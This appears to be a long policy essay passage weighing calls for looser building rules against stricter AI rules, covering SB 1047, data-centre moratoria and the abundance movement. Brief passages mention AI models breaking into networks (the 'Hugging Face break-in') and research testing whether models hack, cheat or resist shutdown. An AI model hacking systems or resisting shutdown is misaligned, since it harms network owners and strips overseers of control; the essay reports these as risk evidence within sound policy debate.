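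Andreessen is more dismissive. In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive and can't want anything. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that whether AI is alive doesn't matter. His complaint that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis is stronger. Researchers can test whether models hack, cheat or resist being switched off, but they can't run an experiment to measure how often superintelligence ends in extinction.

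People therefore guess at how likely AI is to go badly. Understanding AI's sceptical article *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really really badly". The number is his personal judgement, and his phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

The case for delay in the worked example holds even if the chance of disaster is far below 25 per cent. Suppose a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent and accepts that the loss would be 1,000 times a year's benefit. A year's delay would still be worth it if it removed more than a tenth of that risk. Chilson would therefore have to show that the chance is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it, not just that disaster is uncertain.

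The sceptics do not reject all rules either. Chilson wants governance that deals with cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. Kaplan does not believe in the extinction scenario, but he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which is a form of prior approval.

### Would AI rules go the way of nuclear rules?

A reader who commented on Yglesias's essay gave the techno-optimists a better argument than the fallacy. In the reader's version, they accept that not all progress is good but don't trust activists and officials to choose which progress to allow. Mowshowitz can't easily dismiss this, since he has spent years describing how badly officials choose in housing and medicine.

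From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* uses nuclear power to make the same point. It argues that campaigners in the 1970s promised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would provide "sensible guardrails", that the country instead got a de facto ban lasting 50 years, and that AI would be next. "Ban" is too strong, as the Vogtle reactors show, but the objection still holds, because the rules did add to the cost of reactors and many people who supported them only wanted the plants to be safe.

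An AI regulator would face the same lopsided blame that made the FDA cautious. Its officials would also find it easier to police visible problems, such as offensive chatbot answers, than to guard against a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

In *The Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz describes this fear on behalf of his opponents, who expect new rules to favour insiders and restrict "mundane utility", his term for the everyday practical benefits of AI, without guarding against the real danger. Andreessen expects the same and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but those banks grew much larger. If AI rules turned out like this, the country would lose out from the delay and gain almost no safety, as in the last row of the table.

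One reply is that a country can survive overregulating a technology. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, accepts that nuclear rules probably slowed American growth for 45 years, but points out that other industries kept growing and inventing. That is true, but the rules still did great harm, because without more reactors the country burned more coal, and coal smoke kills people. AI Impacts also finds that the American rules seem to have held back nuclear research around the world. If AI rules had a similar reach, they would do more to slow a dangerous technology, but a mistake in them would also do more harm.

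In his posts on particular bills, Mowshowitz replies that AI rules can be narrow. He spent much of 2024 defending SB 1047, a California bill. As he explained in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, it would have required the companies behind the largest models to take steps to ensure those models were safe before release. His *Guide to SB 1047* stresses how few companies the bill covered. Apart from the operators of very large computing clusters, it applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, or at least $10 million to adapt one that large. He called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he expected the $100 million limit to change little in practice, but liked that it made the bill's narrowness obvious. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

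Narrow coverage answers part of the objection. It exempts start-ups, so big companies can't easily use the rules against small rivals. But the rules could still become a heavy burden on the companies they cover, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's did even though it oversees only a few dozen power plants.

So far, AI laws have not followed the nuclear pattern. After the veto, California passed the milder SB 53. Mowshowitz describes New York's RAISE Act in *RTFB* as "centrally a transparency bill", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York matched California's requirements instead of adding a conflicting set. But AI laws are still new, and the nuclear rules took years to accumulate.

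A disclosure law also costs much less than a year's delay. Suppose it costs a hundredth of B and the possible loss is 1,000B. The law would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of disaster by just 0.001 percentage points, which it could plausibly do by revealing one serious problem.

But a law this mild may do very little to prevent extinction, and Mowshowitz seems to know it. In *The Dial of Progress* he imagines that Covid had a 50 per cent chance of mutating into a threat to all of humanity, and concludes that slightly harsher precautions would hardly have helped. By the same reasoning, published safety plans won't stop a dangerous superintelligence. By 2026 he was calling for frontier models to need government approval before release, which is much closer to what happened to nuclear power. He can't defend that requirement by pointing out how light SB 1047 was.

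Crawford supports thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but he opposes any new agency that has to approve AI systems, especially one that expects proof of safety. Collier is more hopeful about regulators and cites aviation, where airliners need official certification before they carry passengers and flying has become both very safe and very common. But aviation regulators learned a great deal from crashes. A regulator of superintelligence might not survive its first disaster, so it would have to learn from near misses like the Hugging Face break-in.

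An AI regulator would also have to work quickly. Nuclear regulators took about 18 months to evaluate TerraPower's reactor, which was fast for them. In the eight months from April to December 2026, AI went from breaking into a small, weakly defended network to breaking into a much better protected one. A regulator that needed 18 months would be judging models that their makers had already replaced. Trump's voluntary tests are quick enough, but they cover only hacking ability.

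## Can one movement argue for both at once?

Even if it is consistent to want fewer rules for building and more for AI, the combination may be politically hopeless. At least one American politician has passed laws of both kinds, but a mass movement for both would be harder to create, because much of the popular opposition to AI now comes from people who want to stop the construction of data centres.

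### The theory of the single dial

Mowshowitz's "dial of progress" may explain why Cowen and Andreessen wouldn't make an exception for AI. If public debate can only push for more or less progress overall, then asking for even one narrow rule against dangerous AI helps the people who block apartments and power lines, and the resulting AI rules will miss the danger anyway. Anyone who believes this has a reason to attack every warning about AI, including the correct ones.

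Mowshowitz draws a parallel with an argument about Covid on 31 March 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed deliberately infecting some young people, in isolation, to reduce the total harm. Cowen then used the label "Hansonian Netherlands" for an article about the weak Dutch lockdown. Hanson protested that he wanted controlled infection with isolation and had never suggested letting the virus spread unchecked. Cowen edited the label but insisted that the proposal would amount to the same thing in practice, because politicians, not Hanson, would be in charge of carrying it out. "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent," he wrote. Hanson asked whether merely allowing small groups to infect themselves would be confused with calls to let the virus spread, and Cowen said yes.

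The exchange shows that Cowen reasoned this way in the first weeks of a pandemic, when governments had to tell everyone what to do within days. It is weaker evidence about his views on AI, which people have had years to discuss. Mowshowitz's theory is also a guess about Cowen's motives, and Mowshowitz told EconTalk that Cowen rejects it.

Mowshowitz thinks the argument is partly right, whether or not Cowen holds it. He remembers the pandemic mostly as a fight between people who always wanted more precautions and people who always wanted fewer. But the advice on masks, surfaces, meeting outdoors and singing did become more sensible. He credits this to people who were willing to support the sensible version of a measure and oppose the stupid one.

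If building and AI had to speed up or slow down together, Mowshowitz would still speed both up, partly because he expects a richer and calmer society to handle AI better. He also expects large gains in fields where building more is plainly good.

Betting on prosperity is strange for someone as afraid of extinction as Mowshowitz. If extinction would be a thousand times as bad as a year of progress is good, one extra percentage point of extinction risk cancels ten years of progress. Prosperity would have to make AI much safer for the bet to be worthwhile. That depends on his theory that stagnation makes people treat AI as their last hope, and he has little evidence for it.

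Mowshowitz would rather avoid the choice, so he offered some trades to people who believe in the dial. People worried about AI would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration, science and everyday uses of AI. In return, the believers would put more of their own effort into those fields, and would decline to discuss extinction in public rather than make bad arguments about it. He also suggested that worried people could work more privately with labs and officials, or ask for heavy spending on safety instead of a slowdown.

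Nobody could commit either camp to such a bargain. Mowshowitz has kept his side of the first trade through Balsa, but the quiet approach is less useful now that senators talk about superintelligence.

### What his readers objected to

Several readers thought the theory was too kind to Cowen and Andreessen. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack thought it more likely that both men, especially Andreessen, were doing ordinary motivated reasoning and had reached their conclusions long before looking at the arguments. Another pointed out that most people already accept regulation of superweapons and don't think of them as "progress". A third noted that Cowen argues with more nuance about immigration. Mowshowitz replied that the theory doesn't require zero nuance, which is reasonable but makes the theory harder to disprove.

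The best objection came from a reader who accused believers in the dial of helping to create it. Early in the pandemic, some officials said that masks didn't work, when they could have said that masks were scarce and nurses needed them first. The reader's view was that the public could have understood the longer message, but officials assumed it couldn't. The theory then becomes an excuse for bad arguments, because anyone who thinks nuance is hopeless will stop offering it. Mowshowitz has some sympathy with this objection, since he ends up asking both camps to argue honestly whatever the other side does.

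### Politicians who turned two dials

California is the clearest counterexample to the idea that asking for AI rules always strengthens the opponents of building. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, which makes large AI developers disclose their safety plans, and the law that allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. Governor Newsom signed both in the autumn of 2025. There is little sign that Wiener's two campaigns damaged each other.

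Texas combined the two differently. It opened commercial land in its larger cities to apartments in 2025, and by August 2026 it had joined New York in pausing data centres, according to *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* in the economics newsletter Noahpinion. President Trump sped up reactor licensing and environmental review before he set up tests for frontier models. All of these governments treated AI as a separate matter from housing or energy, though none had a tidy theory about irreversible harm.

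Political spending can reduce a debate to a choice between more and less regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and by Andreessen, spent heavily against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 161 Part 2*, a post from spring 2026, that Bores was "exactly the foe that AI companies should want", because he understands the technology and looks for rules whose benefits justify their costs. He thought the attacks were backfiring in the race but were mostly meant to frighten other politicians.

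Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, makes a similar complaint in *Failing the Future*, though from a position friendlier to the industry. He argues that a heated contest between two rich political funds turns a complicated set of questions into a choice for or against AI. He expects the companies to lose that contest by 2028, when populists in both parties will have a simple message and moderates will have no record on AI to defend. If he is right, people who say they fear the single dial are partly responsible for it.

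In the same 2026 post, Mowshowitz still argues as though some AI rules can be loosened while others are kept. He supports letting Congress override state AI laws only on subjects where it has made a deliberate decision. Congress could decide, for example, to have no licensing requirements for AI that does professional work. But he thinks it should not override state transparency laws unless it passes its own transparency law or makes a specific case that none is needed. That would loosen the kind of rule that governs Utah's acne software while keeping the kind that applies to frontier labs.

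### Data centres

Data centres are the hardest case for anyone who wants looser rules on building and stricter rules on AI, since a ban on them restricts both at once. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes protests by suburban homeowners in Missouri, teenagers and their parents in Georgia, and conservative farmers in Michigan. Its author welcomes the protests as the start of a working-class coalition against technology billionaires.

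The campaign spread quickly. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* counts proposals for moratoria, or temporary bans, in at least 12 state legislatures. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that Maine's bill was vetoed, while New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a pause by executive order. Her order stops state environmental permits for large new data centers for up to a year while officials study the centers' effects on electricity, water and the environment.

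In 2023 Cowen asked why people who wanted to warn politicians about extinction hadn't recruited car dealers in Republican states, who have a lot of local influence. By 2026 conservative farmers were fighting AI companies, but mostly over things other than extinction. In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) writes that ordinary opponents of a data centre complain that it uses too much power, land or water. James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has reason to play down fear of AI itself, but he allows that vaguer worries about jobs and runaway machines may lie behind these complaints.

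Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to combine local complaints about data centers with the larger fear of AI. In February 2026, in *Yes, We Need a Moratorium on Data Center Construction*, he backed a moratorium in Denver and cited land, water, electricity bills and the loss of tens of millions of jobs. A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, described it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity".

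Later that year Sanders went further and called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and an international effort to prevent it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Axios also notes that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, are on the same side about data centres.

Some people who fear advanced AI want to join this coalition. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* doesn't present a moratorium as good policy but would be willing to "tolerate bits and pieces" of one if it strengthened the bloc against AI and gave people worried about extinction a say in it. Commenters disagreed. The argument is ordinary coalition politics, and it has some force because the narrow laws Mowshowitz defends have never mobilized local residents in large numbers.

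Others doubt that the coalition would help. Andy Masley, who is known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use, is also very worried about advanced AI. He sees the backlash as a chance to get more people thinking seriously about the subject, but doubts that it will make AI safer on its own. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* argues that a moratorium could discredit the movement by tying it to weak environmental arguments. It favours a treaty against superintelligence instead, with international monitoring of the computing power in data centres.

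One writer who had quit a job to work on the dangers of AI described being torn about allies who oppose AI for what the writer considered bad reasons. The writer agrees with them that AI should go more slowly, but thinks the same habit of dwelling on the harms of anything new has done great damage in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The writer therefore still objects to their arguments when they seem wrong. Asterisk draws the same parallel between moratoria and the reflex that blocked homes and clean energy.

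Moratoria on data centres resemble the bad AI rules that the dial's believers predict. A county that refuses a site can't tell whether the computers would answer customers' emails or train a dangerous model. The company can also build elsewhere, which is why Noahpinion argues that a few state bans would hardly slow AI. A national ban would slow it more, because training needs enormous computing power, but it would also restrict harmless services and might push some construction abroad.

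Opponents of a national ban also struggle to be consistent. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, objects that Sanders's bill would deprive towns and states of their "longstanding role in determining what infrastructure is built". Towns also use that role to keep out apartments. Frazier could reply that local control is at least better than a federal ban, but Mowshowitz could hardly use Frazier's argument, since Mowshowitz thinks towns are the wrong size to decide on housing.

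Mowshowitz dislikes giving neighbours and lawyers the power to stop construction, but he also wants the most advanced AI to come more slowly. These aims conflict when a town considers blocking a data centre. Government approval of frontier models would resolve the conflict, because officials would judge the models directly and the town would have no reason to block the building over concerns about the AI.

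### Who belongs in the abundance movement?

The quarrel has divided the abundance movement, whose views on building are the closest to Mowshowitz's. The movement is a loose alliance that blames rules limiting the supply of homes, energy and infrastructure for holding down living standards. It takes its name from *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, complains that the movement has become too frightened of AI. He attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to people, on the left and right, who dislike the risk and disruption of a market economy driven by technology. He thus explains a view about one technology by a general attitude to change. That explanation may fit some of Sanders's supporters, but it doesn't fit Mowshowitz, who would accept a lot more disruption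 almost everywhere outside AI.

The opposite complaint is that the movement is too close to the AI companies. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, reports that the programme of the movement's 2025 conference covered AI as much as housing. One of the sponsors was a trade group funded by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm. Gyauch-Lewis also traces much of the movement's money to Silicon Valley, including a $120 million fund launched by the foundation Open Philanthropy, half of it from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe.

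The ties are real, but not all of them are to groups that want faster AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Gyauch-Lewis concedes that the movement's ideas don't require enthusiasm for AI.

Her better argument, about procedure, is that communities now fight data centres with the same public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits that the movement complains about. She cites xAI's site in Memphis, which ran gas turbines without a permit, as an example of what happens when a company gets around them. An abundance supporter can answer that a limit on pollution differs from an endless right to object, and that xAI broke the first kind of rule. But the movement would then have to say which reviews it would keep, instead of relying on slogans about red tape.

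Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the abundance magazine The Argument, replied that developers have little trouble building data centres and don't need a movement to help them, unlike people who want to build homes in expensive cities. The Revolving Door Project, which studies corporate influence on government, responded that this didn't contradict the original article. Both sides may be right, since a movement can have close ties to an industry that doesn't need its help.

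Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, has put similar pressure on people who campaign for AI safety. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) argues that anyone who truly expects a catastrophe should accept sacrifices from their preferred policies. He compares this to chemotherapy, which harms the patient to kill the cancer, and to knocking down part of a building to contain a fire.

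Hauser's argument counts against people who say that AI might kill everyone and then reject every blunt measure as bad economics. But patients accept chemotherapy because it works on their cancer, and the argument likewise supports a harsh measure only if that measure would greatly reduce the danger. A patchwork of local bans on data centres probably wouldn't. The argument counts more strongly against somebody who rejects a national or international limit on computing power, because such a limit might greatly reduce the danger.

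Yglesias has tried to keep the two subjects apart. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned because he thought self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says the resignation mattered because most people assume that anyone who really thought AI was dangerous would stop building it. He asks sceptics to explain why they doubt the danger instead of calling people who worry about it weird. His long record of arguing for more housing makes it harder to dismiss him as an enemy of progress. Mowshowitz hoped his first trade would have roughly the same effect.

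### What polls can show

The polls that The New Republic collected suggest that the public distinguishes between kinds of building rather than supporting or opposing all of it. Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, found that only 44 per cent of respondents would support a data centre, fewer than would support a gas-fired power station or a nuclear reactor.

Opinion on data centres was also unsettled. Politico and the polling firm Public First found 37 per cent in favour, 28 per cent against and 28 per cent neither supporting nor opposing them. Republicans favoured them by 45 to 26, while Democrats opposed them by 36 to 33. According to Morning Consult, opponents of a ban on building them led supporters by two points in October 2025, but supporters led by five points in November. The New Republic gives these results without sample sizes or the exact questions, so small differences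 between them mean little.

Voters have shown stronger feeling in local elections. In 2025 John McAuliff won a seat in Virginia's legislature after linking his Republican opponent to data centres, and Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission amid anger about electricity prices. These voters may have cared about their bills and not at all about superintelligence.

None of these figures links a person's view of AI rules to their view of new apartments. A better poll would ask the same people whether they would accept a nearby apartment block, power line or data centre, and whether they would accept a law requiring government approval of frontier models. If a single attitude to regulation shapes both views, people who reject the apartments should be much more likely to want the law. If the two answers are unrelated, Mowshowitz has potential supporters whom neither the abundance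 movement nor the campaign against data centres represents.
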